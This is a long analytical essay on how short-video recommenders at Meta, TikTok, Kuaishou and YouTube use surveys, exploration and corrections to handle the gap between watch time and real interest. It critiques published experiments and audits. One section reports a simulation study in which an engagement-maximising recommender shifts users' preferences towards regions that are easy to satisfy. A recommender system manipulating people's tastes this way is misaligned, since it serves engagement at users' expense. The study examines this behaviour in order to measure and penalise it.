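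Suppose a platform sends 10,000 surveys to frequent users and 10,000 to occasional ones. Among frequent users, 3% respond, and 80% of respondents say they liked the video. Among occasional users, 1% respond, and 50% of respondents say they liked it. In total, 290 of the 400 answers are positive, or 72.5%. Weighting frequent users' answers by 1/0.03 and occasional users' answers by 1/0.01 makes the two groups count equally, and the figure falls to 65%.

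Next, a small model learns to predict how people would have answered about all the other viewings. Meta's version uses the main ranking model's predictions as inputs, along with extra information about the viewer and the video. The main model has already learned much about both, so the small one mostly has to learn how those predictions relate to stated interest. A few thousand answers a day can be enough. Meta does something similar on Instagram, where it predicts whether a viewer would tap "Interested" if the button appeared below a reel. One input is which creators' reels the viewer has left within three seconds, so even this prediction of explicit feedback depends partly on watch time.

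The last step is to add the prediction to the ranking score. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give the formula that TikTok uses:

final score = other terms + w₁ × s₁ + … + wₙ × sₙ

Each s is the predicted probability of a particular survey answer, and each w is that answer's weight. In the earlier scoring example, video A scored 22 and video B scored 20. If A has a 30% chance of a positive survey answer and B has a 60% chance, a survey weight of 5 raises the scores to 23.5 and 23, so A still plays first. A weight of 10 raises them to 25 and 26, so B plays first.

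Kuaishou's method, EASQ, builds survey answers into the main ranking model instead of adding a separate survey term. Li, He and colleagues add a small set of extra parameters to the model and train them only on survey answers, so that the far more numerous viewings can't outweigh the answers. A further training objective pushes the main score to rank videos that people called satisfying above those they called dissatisfying.

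### Meta's interest survey on Facebook Reels

In January 2026, Meta described its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model, which predicts whether a video will match a viewer's interests. Meta modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest in the ranking and moves down those with low predicted interest. It also uses the model before ranking, to revise its profiles of viewers' interests and find more candidate videos that fit those interests.

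Meta compared UTIS with the rules of thumb it had previously used to identify true interests. Precision, the share of selected videos that viewers rated as matching their interests, rose from 48.3% with the rules of thumb to 63.2% with UTIS. Recall, the share of all matching videos that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of all videos classified correctly, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

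Together these figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos counted as matches. The table converts the percentages into approximate numbers of videos.

| For every 1,000 surveyed videos | Earlier heuristics | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Selected as matching the viewer's interests | 370 | 410 |
| Selected correctly | 180 | 260 |
| Matching videos missed | 210 | 130 |

The heuristics were a weak baseline. Selecting videos at random would have given a precision of about 39%, and a rule that called every video a mismatch would have had an accuracy of about 61%, slightly higher than that of the heuristics. UTIS is clearly better than both random selection and this rule, although more than a third of the videos it selects are still mismatches.

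Social Media Today misread the 48.3% as the "alignment" of Meta's recommendation systems with true user interests, and reported that this had since risen to more than 70%. The 48.3% is the precision of the heuristics, which were only one way of inferring interest, and the figure above 70% is the accuracy of UTIS. The 48.3% also isn't a score for watch time. Meta's announcement doesn't list the signals behind the heuristics, so we can't tell from it how well watch time alone would have done.

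Meta then ran an A/B test of UTIS with more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. This is better evidence about viewers' interests than most live tests of watch-time corrections provide, because people in both groups rated the videos. However, the model had been trained to predict answers to the same kind of survey question, and Meta doesn't report margins of error or define total engagement.

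*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that survey results can be biased even in a randomized A/B test, because answering is optional. Suppose half the viewers in each group are satisfied, and everyone in the old feed responds 2% of the time. If the only effect of the new feed is that satisfied viewers respond 2.2% of the time, the share of positive answers rises from 50% to 52.4%. That is a relative increase of almost 5%, about the size of Meta's result, even though no one is more satisfied. Meta weighted the answers it used for training, but didn't say in its announcement whether it also weighted the ratings in the test.

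### Asking whether viewers will come back

Meta's Retentive Relevance survey asks people how likely they are to return for similar posts. Bakhshi and colleagues compared the responses with answers to two other questions, in separate surveys across 18 countries with roughly 59,000 to 76,000 responses each. The table shows how much each answer helped a model predict whether the person would return the next day.

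| Information available to the model | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 78.2% |
| Likelihood of returning for similar posts | 83.0% |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference to the company's forecast. This gives a company that wants people to return a good reason to prefer that question, but it gives viewers no such reason. "Was this video worth your time?" comes closest to asking about benefit, because it prompts people to think about what else they could have done, but it made no significant difference in this comparison.

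The return question asks people to predict their own behaviour. Someone who opens the app every evening and wishes they didn't can truthfully answer "Very likely". Before the survey, Bakhshi and colleagues interviewed eight people, who clearly distinguished "Was this good?" from "Will I come back for more like this?" This suggests that the wording was clear, but it also means that the answer to the second question can't be used as an answer to the first.

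Still, the measure does overlap with viewers' judgements. People who gave high ratings when asked about returning for a type of content also tended to say it was worth their time (a correlation of 0.63) and matched their interests (0.58). The A/B test offers some further support. Bakhshi and colleagues boosted a video if the predicted chance of a positive answer was above 76% and demoted it if the chance was below 38%. Sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large, while "Not interested" feedback fell by 2.6% and reported content by about 1.4%. The more noticeable change was that people objected less often to what they saw, which they presumably welcomed.

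Even so, this measures something closer to the company's own goal, expressed through viewers' answers, than to viewers' interests. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day return and a 14-day test can't establish longer-run value to users, and they name pursuing retention at the expense of well-being as a risk. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) similarly distinguishes surface-level engagement from meaningful use that fits people's values.

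### Declared interests and shorter views

Instagram lets people state their interests without waiting for a survey. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system in which a language model uses someone's recent activity to list their apparent interests in ordinary words. The person can add "Painting", for example, or remove "Reality TV", and the recommender adjusts its recommendations.

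When 393 users reviewed 7,261 of the listed interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. Of the ones they rejected, 41% reflected videos they had watched without being interested, which was the most common reason for a mistake. These mistakes made up only about 5% of all the interests reviewed, so viewing history was usually a fair guide.

Guo and colleagues also compared Reels recommendations that matched an interest the viewer had declared with other recommendations shown to the same group of viewers. People liked 11.55% of the matched videos and 9.90% of the others. They tapped 6.44 positive content controls for every negative one on the matched videos, compared with 2.95 on the others. Yet they spent 10% less time on each matched video, and the share they skipped within three seconds was 1.6 percentage points higher.

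A ranker that scored the two sets by viewing time would have ranked the one that people liked less often and objected to more above the other. This is unusually direct evidence that watch time and interest can diverge, because viewers had named their interests themselves, whereas the earlier corrections had to infer interest from patterns in watch time or other behaviour.

The comparison is descriptive, however, and several things besides interest could explain the shorter views. Instagram boosts videos that match a newly declared interest and reserves some top positions for them. Other videos are selected partly for their predicted viewing time, so people would probably watch them for longer even if interest and watch time normally went together. An AI judge also rated about 13% of the matched recommendations as off topic, which may account for some of the early skips. Guo and colleagues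 don't adjust viewing time for video length, so the gap could be smaller or larger among videos of equal length.

The result also depends on the comparison. People spent 26% more time on the matched recommendations than on videos they viewed through Instagram's search, where they had also stated what they wanted. This may be because people skim search results until they find the video they want.

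Guo and colleagues ran a randomised test of whether the system delivers what people request. When they switched off all the components that serve declared interests, the share of new interests that received a matching video on the same day fell by 33.5 percentage points. The ordinary recommender would therefore have left many of these requests unmet, at least at first. But the test measured delivery, so it doesn't show whether people were happier with the videos they got.

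### Who answers, and what they are judging

Weighting corrects for non-response only if the people who respond have similar opinions to comparable people who don't. In the earlier example, half of the occasional users who responded had liked the video. If those who disliked it were half as likely to respond, the true share would be a third, and the true overall figure would be about 57% instead of the weighted 65%. The weights could fix this only if the model could distinguish the two groups without using their answers.

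Live results suggest that the correction still helps. When Christakopoulou and colleagues used it to rank recommendations, unsatisfying experiences fell overall and fell much more among groups that rarely answered surveys, but rose slightly in the group that answered most. The researchers also limited how large or small a weight could be, accepting some remaining bias because a few rare responders could otherwise dominate the training.

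At TikTok, Yu and colleagues studied the quarter of survey recipients who were least likely to respond. In this group, weighting raised their model's score for ranking satisfaction answers from 0.71 to 0.855, where guessing would score 0.5. They could calculate these scores only from the people in the group who did respond, so the scores don't measure how accurate the model is for people who never answer surveys.

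The timing of the question can exclude some opinions too. Kuaishou waits until someone has watched for at least seven seconds or reached the halfway point, so that the answer reflects a real viewing. Its survey therefore misses most videos that people reject at once. Bakhshi and colleagues also surveyed skipped videos, which fills this gap but requires asking some people about a clip they barely saw.

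Sparse answers also make it hard to check whether a survey model works for individuals. A ranker has to choose between videos for the same person, but Yu and colleagues rarely had several answers from one viewer to compare. They used likes, shares, reports and dislikes instead. Asking more often would produce more data, but each question interrupts the feed, and Yu and colleagues warn that some people may already answer at random.

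Even an honest answer is a judgement about one video at one moment. Li, He and colleagues designed Kuaishou's question to capture the immediate experience rather than longer-term interests or values. A viewer could be satisfied with each of 20 clips and still regret the hour they took, as in the earlier example of Feed A. Bakhshi and colleagues suggest surveys about whole sessions as future work. These would come closer to measuring whether viewers benefit, but would make it harder to tell which video was responsible for a good or bad answer.

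### When the survey score becomes the target

Survey answers are a useful check on a recommender partly because the recommender isn't optimized for them. Once predicted answers enter the ranking score, they become another proxy objective. The system then favors videos with high predicted answers, including those whose predictions are too high. Creators could also start asking viewers to tap "Satisfied", just as they have asked for likes.

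A survey model built on engagement predictions will give two videos the same score if their predicted watch time, likes and other inputs are the same, even if viewers would answer the survey quite differently about them. Adding information about the viewers and videos reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Companies may also favour surveys that agree with engagement. Li, He and colleagues support the validity of Kuaishou's survey by showing that people engaged more than usual with videos they called satisfying, and less with those they called dissatisfying. Some agreement is reassuring, but a survey is most valuable where it disagrees with behaviour, and under this test such disagreement would make the survey look less valid. Yu and colleagues note that TikTok's survey satisfaction rate correlates strongly with its number of daily users. Meta reports that every use of UTIS it deployed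 improved retention. If using a survey made people happier but led them to use the app less, the company might never have deployed it, although none of these sources describes such a case.

We therefore can't tell from the published results how often the two goals conflict. In Kuaishou's week-long test of EASQ, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one feed and 0.5% in the other, and total watch time rose by about 0.5% in both. The number of videos viewed rose slightly more than watch time, so people spent a little less time on each video. This is consistent with the Instagram comparison, but the difference is small and Li, He and colleagues give no margins of error.

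Platforms can limit the damage by keeping the survey weight modest and checking the result against survey answers that the model never trained on. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, 2026) takes a step in this direction at Kuaishou. The method treats behavioural signals as partial and often conflicting proxies for satisfaction, estimates the uncertainty of each predicted score, and compares the resulting rankings with questionnaire answers. A stricter check would use a different question from the one in training and try harder to reach people who usually ignore surveys.

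## How recommendations shape the data they learn from

A recommender gets watch times, likes and survey answers only for the videos it shows, so its training data depend on its earlier recommendations. Researchers call the resulting distortion exposure bias.

A recommender tends to correct predictions of watch time that are too high, but predictions that are too low can last because the feed may never show the clips that would correct them. Suppose a feed plays clips on a topic only when the model predicts at least 15 seconds of watching. One viewer would watch pranks for 10 seconds on average and bicycle repair for 20, but the model predicts 20 for pranks and 10 for bicycle repair. The feed plays pranks, the viewer swipes them away, and the prediction falls until the feed stops playing them. Bicycle repair never appears, so the logs contain no watch times that could correct the prediction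 of 10 seconds.

Real recommenders are less rigid than this. They can infer a viewer's interests from similar viewers, and they will occasionally show a repair clip. But a topic that rarely appears still produces little evidence of interest, so it tends to stay rare. The same loop can amplify other errors, such as the exaggerated effect of video length.

### What randomly inserted videos show

One remedy is to show people some videos that the recommender did not choose. Kuaishou did this to build a public dataset, which *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes. Each time the recommender produced a list of videos for a selected user, there was a fixed, undisclosed probability that the system would replace one of them with a video drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. Between 22 April and 8 May 2022, the system made 1,186,059 of these replacements for 27,285 users, who did not know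 about them.

The random videos give researchers a fairer test of a new model. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025), for example, trains models on Kuaishou's ordinary logs and tests them on the random videos. A model that only imitated the old recommender would do worse on the random videos than on other ordinary logs.

In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the data to check what can be learned about different topics from ordinary logs. They compared ordinary and random viewings involving the same 12,472 people and 5,486 videos. The average completion ratio, capped at 100%, was 34% in the ordinary feed and 13% for random insertions. Ordinary logs therefore greatly overstate how much of these videos people would watch if the recommender hadn't chosen who saw them. The gap isn't an exact measure of the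 recommender's skill, because each set paired people with different videos, at different times and places in the feed.

The order of the topics changed less. Across 38 categories, the two rankings by completion ratio had a correlation of 0.78 and shared seven of their top ten. The correlation was only 0.44 for clicks and 0.47 for long views, so the ordinary logs are more trustworthy for ranking topics by completion ratio than by either of those measures.

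A short period of random insertions can also correct later figures. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap for each category in April and used it to correct the ordinary logs from 1 to 8 May. The average error fell from 18.5 percentage points to 2.5, compared with 5.3 when they used a single correction for all categories.

The low completion ratio for random videos is consistent with the earlier warning that random recommendations can make people's feeds worse. Even a million insertions drew on a pool of only 7,583 videos, while the same users' ordinary logs contain about 32 million.

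### Exploring without choosing at random

An approach with smaller drawbacks is to reserve some places in the feed for new or rarely seen videos, but still pick ones that seem to suit each viewer. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a large short-video platform where Google runs the recommender. An ordinary A/B test would have missed much of the benefit because both groups of users draw on the same library, so a video that found its audience through the reserved places would become popular in the other group too. The researchers therefore divided the videos between the groups as well as the users.

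Each video was promoted only until it reached a set number of positive interactions, and only the interactions it earned afterwards were counted. With reserved places, 58% more videos passed 1,000 further positive interactions within a week, and 54% more passed ten million within three months. Many videos that the old system had neglected could evidently find a large audience.

In a separate four-week test, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the library from each user. Fewer users each day had a satisfying interaction, as predicted by a survey model, and the loss grew over time. They infer that a larger pool of discovered videos makes people more satisfied. That is plausible, but hiding videos at random also removes established favourites, so it isn't simply the reverse of exploring new ones. A six-week test supports the inference more directly. It added more randomness to a video's score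 the less certain the model's prediction was, and both the number of satisfied daily users and the range of topics they responded to increased.

Exploration can reduce engagement at first. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) reports a slight drop in time spent when a platform reserved a place for fresh videos. *PinEqualizer* (2026) reports that in a long-running comparison at Pinterest, later gains in retention outweighed the short-term losses.

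### Correcting scores for familiarity

YouTube's engineers have tackled a related loop by changing the scores. People tend to give higher ratings to familiar videos, so a model trained on those ratings predicts higher ratings for familiar videos and the feed repeats them. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation*, correct the predicted rating as follows:

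corrected score = predicted rating / average predicted rating at that level of familiarity

Familiarity includes how often and how recently the viewer has watched similar videos or the same channel. Suppose the average prediction is 0.8 for channels a viewer watches often and 0.5 for new ones. Dividing each video's prediction by the average for its group gives a familiar video with a prediction of 0.84 a corrected score of 1.05, and a new one with a prediction of 0.6 a score of 1.2, so the new video ranks higher. When there are too many combinations of familiarity factors to average directly, a small neural network estimates the average.

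YouTube has launched the correction. In an A/B test, the share of watch time that went to videos new to the viewer rose by 0.83 percentage points, and the share for familiar content fell by 0.63. Total watch time rose by only 0.05%, and exposure for emerging creators by 0.03%. Each of these estimates falls outside its own printed confidence interval, so the table has an error and the precision of the results is unclear.

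The correction adjusts predictions of satisfaction, not watch time, but it has the same weakness as many corrections for video length. People return to some channels because they like them, and dividing by the average treats that whole advantage as bias. Ren and colleagues report stable short-term satisfaction, which suggests that YouTube can make its feed less repetitive with little downside, but the test doesn't show that viewers preferred the result.

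### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

A field experiment in China suggests how much a brief change to a feed might matter. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign on an unnamed short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep.

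The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the treatment group and the rest to the control group, and the researchers analysed 100,000 people from each. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the reminder clips' scores for treated users. Each user's bonus ended once a reminder clip appeared in their feed. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, where clips could still appear without a boost.

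Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group during the campaign, and overall use was 2.18% higher. Overall use then stayed about 0.8 to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

Among people who saw a reminder because of the boost, late-night use rose by an estimated 93% of the sample's average late-night use. Only people who were already up at night could receive the boost, so they probably started well above that average and increased their own use by less than 93%.

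The random assignment is good evidence that the campaign caused the increase. The two groups had used the app almost equally the week before, and among people who never opened the app at night, the groups did not differ. The researchers calculated their margins of error as if each day of a person's use were separate evidence, which makes the results look too precise. But even if all eight days of the campaign counted as one observation per person, both increases would remain well above zero.

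### The case for an algorithmic explanation

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some people too little celebrity content. In their theory, ordinary viewing provided too little evidence to correct this, and the campaign supplied the rest through what they call forced exploration.

Their model assumes that a platform changes its recommendations only when the revised estimate of someone's interest differs enough from the old one. They call the range of smaller differences the "inaction zone". Suppose celebrity clips make up 2% of a feed, the viewer would ideally have 12%, and the platform ignores changes of less than two percentage points. Ordinary viewing contains so little information that the new estimate gives it a weight of only 0.1:

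0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%

The estimate has moved by only one point, so the feed stays the same. If the response to a boosted clip raises the weight to 0.5, the estimate becomes 7% and the feed changes. The change can outlast the boost because the platform now has a different estimate of the viewer's interests.

Several results fit this account. The extra use continued after the campaign, and the mix of recommendations changed. Topics that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the experiment gained the most. Live-stream viewing, which lies outside the short-video recommender, did not change. That counts against the idea that the reminders simply made people fonder of the app.

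People watched a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category, with no significant link to how closely the category was related to celebrities. If the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, the increase should have been largest for topics related to celebrities. Luo and colleagues take the broad increase as a sign that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each topic. They also argue that persuasion, novelty or a simple reminder effect would have faded sooner and affected fewer topics.

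### Weak points in the explanation

Celebrity videos' share of the feed rose from 2.03% to about 2.06% during the campaign and was about 2.04% over the following eight weeks. Games gained much more, going from 3.92% to about 4.07%. If the system had discovered a hidden demand for celebrity videos, their share should have grown noticeably.

The theory also predicts the largest changes for people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender would have had the most to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern, but none of the differences between groups is statistically significant.

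The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Users received about 400 videos a day, so one boosted clip was roughly one video in 3,200 over the campaign. A single clip could hardly have improved a week's viewing by itself, so the recommender would have had to learn from it and change the rest of the feed within days. The researchers could not inspect the recommender, so they inferred this step from the feeds that followed.

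A change in sleeping habits could explain part of the result. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns, whereas the mix of topics changed. But people may watch different things at 2 a.m., and a recommender would learn from those choices too, so the extra late-night use could have led to the new mix of topics. Live-stream viewing did not change, which is some evidence against this, since people who stayed up later would probably have watched more of everything. Forced exploration remains a reasonable explanation, but the experiment provides much stronger evidence that use increased than it does for why.

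### Whether the extra viewing served the viewers

Luo and colleagues say the new feeds better matched "latent demand", meaning interests that the recommender had not yet detected. Their evidence is that people watched more, but this doesn't show whether the videos were more rewarding or just harder to stop watching, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

The generous reading is harder to accept here because the platform had launched the campaign on the grounds that excessive late-night viewing makes people lose sleep, and much of the increase came between 1 and 5 a.m. Some viewers may have been glad they stayed up for videos they valued, and others may have regretted it the next morning. The experiment did not measure sleep, satisfaction or well-being, so "latent demand" here means only that people will watch more when the feed changes. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the tension and suggest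 that future experiments include surveys or measures of well-being.

### Trying to remove a topic on TikTok

Viewers can also try to change the loop. Kaplan and colleagues tested how well this works on TikTok with a sock-puppet audit, which uses automated accounts whose behaviour the researchers control. They ran the mobile app on simulated phones and found a way to clone an account by sending TikTok a copy of its viewing history. They then made the clones behave differently, so they could attribute differences between the feeds to that behaviour rather than to past viewing.

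The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each account first searched for its topic and watched 25 videos. It then went through 200 videos in the main feed, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the rest within two seconds. Cooking and sports betting videos each reached 44.5% of the feed, and fitness videos reached 38%. In accounts that skipped everything, cooking videos made up 8.5% of the feed and the other two topics 1.5% each.

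The researchers next tested ways of getting rid of cooking videos, using two clones for each behaviour. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 recommendations for clones that kept watching them, 16% for clones that skipped them and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not interested". The last figure was close to the level in an unpersonalised feed. These figures compare different accounts over the same period, so they don't show how much any one account's feed changed.

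The clones that used "Not interested" watched each cooking video before pressing the button, so pressing it outweighed the watch time. TikTok can evidently give explicit feedback a lot of weight. But viewers have to find the button, which appears only in the share menu or after a long press on the video. In 15 longer runs across the three topics, it produced a clearly larger reduction than skipping in only ten.

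In the last stage, some accounts stopped objecting and went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues counted it as a relapse if such an account received significantly more videos on the topic than a matching account that kept objecting.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
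| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

These accounts also watched every video on the topic that appeared, so their results don't show that a topic comes back as soon as someone stops objecting. A quick return suits someone who has changed their mind, but for someone trying to give up betting, a few weak moments could undo 200 videos' worth of effort. TikTok's recommender can't easily tell from people's viewing which of these situations they are in.

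Sports betting may have returned less often because it was rare to begin with. Once it had nearly vanished from the feed, the accounts had few chances to show renewed interest in it. This feedback loop can hide topics a person would enjoy, but it can also help keep out topics they have rejected.

Real viewers behave less consistently than these accounts. They like, share and follow, and they usually replace an unwanted topic with something else they enjoy. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't claim that real users would see changes of the same size.

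### Changing what people like

The feedback loop changes the platform's estimate of what people want, and a recommender might also change what they want. If some tastes produce more engagement than others, a system that optimizes for long-term engagement could increase it by shifting people towards those tastes, even if nobody designed it to manipulate them.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated how recommendations can shift users' preferences. Each user has a preference, represented as a direction on a circle, and chooses items close to it. Users also expect future recommendations to resemble past ones, and their preferences drift towards ones they expect to be easy to satisfy.

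Most users start with preferences near 130 degrees. Their choices become more predictable at 80 degrees, and even more so at 270, so a recommender can get more engagement from users whose preferences shift to either point. One recommender maximises immediate engagement and another maximises total engagement over time. A third also plans ahead, but part of its reward depends on how users would have valued their choices under their initial preferences and under what Carroll and colleagues call their "natural" preferences, the ones they would have developed with random recommendations.

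| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the extra rewards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving users into one region of the circle. Their choices there had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction, but less strongly, so planning only for the short term reduces the problem without removing it.

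Carroll and colleagues built the attractive regions into the simulation and chose a setting in which the long-term recommender would act on its incentive. The results show that the incentive can produce manipulation under these assumptions, but not how common it is. The extra rewards also depend on a debatable standard, which counts movement away from a user's starting preferences against the recommender. This would include someone coming to love opera through good recommendations. The researchers accept that the method will penalise some harmless changes.

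### Evidence from real platforms

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how far undesirable shifts in preference occur in practice. The later work covered here has not filled that gap. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes ways to model preference changes, using either theories from psychology and opinion research or patterns learned from data. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) covers experiments with real customers, but these experiments mostly measure clicks, purchases and the variety of what people choose. At the retailer Wayfair, for example, customers who received personalised recommendations searched more and were more likely to buy than those shown popular products. A recommender can have that effect by helping people find what they already wanted.

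The TikTok audit can't show whether recommendations change people's tastes, because it used automated accounts, which have no tastes to change. Everything in their feeds reflects TikTok's response to their behaviour. The sleep-reminder experiment involved real people, but Luo and colleagues assume in their model that people's preferences stayed fixed while the platform's estimate of them improved. If the campaign had instead given some people a new taste for games or late-night viewing, much of the data would look the same.

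Random insertions could help to separate changes in people's tastes from changes in the videos they are offered. A platform could assign people to different recommenders for several months, then put the same randomly chosen videos into everyone's feeds, much as Kuaishou did. If the groups responded differently to those videos, their tastes would have changed. To find the kind of shift that Carroll and colleagues simulated, researchers would also need to check whether the new tastes made it easier to keep people watching.

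## The shift from political videos to entertainment on YouTube Shorts

In a sock-puppet audit, *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts*, Cakmak, Agarwal and Poudel (2025) used automated browsers to follow chains of recommendations that began with political clips. The recommendations turned to entertainment almost at once, and their tone became more cheerful. Cakmak and colleagues think this probably happens because YouTube's system optimises for engagement. The audit is good evidence of the shift to entertainment, but it did not measure what the system maximises, and several other explanations fit the results.

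### How the audit worked

The researchers searched for Shorts on three subjects as starting points, or seeds. They found 2,124 clips about the territorial disputes in the South China Sea and 281 about Taiwan's presidential election of January 2024. The Taiwan set is small because it includes only clips published between 9 and 25 January. They found another 2,137 general clips by searching for YouTube's 15 content categories, which include comedy and "News & Politics".

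A program opened each seed video in a fresh browser with no login, cookies or viewing history, then scrolled through the next 50 recommendations. It did this under three conditions, watching each video for 3, 15 or up to 60 seconds.

The 685,842 videos that the paper reports are the sum of 4,542 seeds and their 681,300 recommendations. This total counts every appearance of a video in every chain, so the number of different videos may be much smaller.

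GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, then read each video's title and transcript. It rated how relevant the video was to the original subject and labelled the topic as politics, entertainment or something else. It also labelled the emotion in the text as joy, sadness, anger, fear or neutral.

### What came after the first video

In both political sets, relevance to the original subject fell from high or medium in the seed videos to nearly zero at the first recommendation. The table shows content drift, the change in topic or tone along a chain of recommendations, for all three sets.

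| Seeds | Topic of the recommendations | Tone of the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| South China Sea | Mostly entertainment from the first recommendation | More joyful and less angry than the seeds |
| Taiwan election | Mostly entertainment, with some other non-political videos | Mainly neutral at first, then more joyful |
| General | Mostly entertainment, as in the seeds, while politics fell from about 10% to almost nothing | Joyful or neutral, as in the seeds |

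The recommended videos were also far more popular than the seeds. In all three sets, views, likes and comments rose sharply after the first video and then mostly levelled off.

The topic labels are more reliable than the emotion labels. Cakmak and colleagues had no labelled collection of Shorts to test GPT-4o on, so they used benchmarks from other domains. The model averaged about 85% accuracy when labelling the topics of news articles and headlines, and 79% when matching passages to questions. It averaged only 67% when labelling the emotions in Reddit comments and written conversations.

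Random mistakes would make a change in tone look smaller. If the share of joyful videos rose from 20% to 80% and the model labeled joy correctly 67% of the time, the measured share would rise only from about 40% to 60%. Mistakes that depend on the type of video are more worrying. If GPT-4o tended to label song titles as joyful, for example, a feed with more music would seem more cheerful than it was.

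Even perfectly accurate emotion labels would add little to the finding about topics. Jokes and songs are usually more cheerful than reports of naval stand-offs, so a feed that replaced such reports with jokes and songs for any reason would become more cheerful. To show that the system recommends videos because they are cheerful, researchers would need to compare cheerful and angry videos on the same topic.

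### Whether viewing time mattered

The paper reports that viewing time had no meaningful effect on relevance, that topics shifted more in the 60-second sessions, and that longer viewing led to "more sustained drift". These statements seem to conflict.

The first two statements are compatible because they describe different things. Relevance had fallen almost as far as it could by the first recommendation, regardless of viewing time. The mix of unrelated videos varied later. In the 60-second sessions, this mix fluctuated more after about the tenth recommendation, often when advertisements or sponsored videos appeared. Some of the apparent effect of viewing time on topic, tone and popularity may therefore come from advertising. The third statement is harder to support because the chains had left the original subject under every condition.

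The audit also barely tested the effect of viewing time. Each browser appears to have watched every clip for the same length of time, up to the end of the clip, so it never showed a preference for politics. In the earlier simulation on Shorts, sessions that lingered on relevant clips got very different recommendations. The audit therefore can't show what Shorts would recommend to someone who lingers on political clips and swipes the rest away.

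### A feed that ignores the first video

Recommendations that lose nearly all connection with the seed in one step suggest a feed that hardly uses the seed and shows new visitors its usual popular videos. If YouTube were leading viewers gradually from politics to something more engaging, the first few recommendations would probably keep some of that connection.

The main results could all appear even if the feed never reacted to politics. Suppose every new browser gets a feed of 75% entertainment, 2% politics and 23% everything else, whatever it watches first. Recommendation chains that start with political clips would drop from nearly 100% politics to 2% in one step, and chains from a general sample that was 10% political would also drop to 2%. The recommended videos would be more popular than the starting videos, because the researchers found the starting videos by keyword while the feed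 favors popular ones.

The "shift" would then be the difference between the videos the researchers chose and the ones YouTube normally shows to viewers it knows nothing about. The fall in the general set is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Cakmak and colleagues see it as a sign that the system avoids recommending political videos, but "News & Politics" was one of their 15 search terms, so the 10% starting level depends on how they searched.

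Engagement optimisation could still produce a standard feed for new visitors. If they watch comedy for longer than videos about foreign policy, a system that ranks by predicted watch time will show them comedy. But the audit has no data on how long real people watch either kind of video, or on whether political clips make them leave. Public view counts can't substitute for this data, because they partly reflect what YouTube recommended earlier.

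Cakmak made a stronger claim in remarks quoted in Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content*, saying that the platform pushes people towards happier topics to increase engagement and earn more money. Dataconomy (2025) reports that YouTube and Google did not comment on the study, so the motive remains Cakmak's interpretation.

### Follow-up work on the same subjects

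*A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (Cakmak and Agarwal, 2025), a smaller study by two of the same researchers, looked at images instead of titles and transcripts. The researchers followed 500 South China Sea seeds and 500 general ones for ten recommendations each, again in fresh browsers. They extracted the most visually distinctive frames, had a language model write captions for them, and converted the frames and captions into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar images or texts close together.

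The South China Sea seeds formed a tight cluster, and many of their recommendations fell outside it. The general seeds were more varied and overlapped more with their recommendations. A feed that ignored the seeds would produce the same pattern, since a broad sample of Shorts resembles the usual feed more than a collection of clips about one maritime dispute does.

The spread of the recommendations also counts against that explanation. The variance of the frames was 89 for recommendations that followed South China Sea clips and 60 for those that followed general ones. For the captions, it was 79 and 47. If the seeds had no influence, the two sets should have had about the same variance. The seeds may therefore have had some effect, as the extra non-entertainment videos in the Taiwan chains also suggest.

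The average distances that Cakmak and Agarwal report are hard to interpret. The researchers scaled every embedding to a length of one, so no two could be more than 2 apart, yet the averages run as high as 16.7. They probably measured distances on the simplified map that they used to draw the results. Such maps keep similar items together but can stretch larger distances, which makes it difficult to compare the spread of two datasets.

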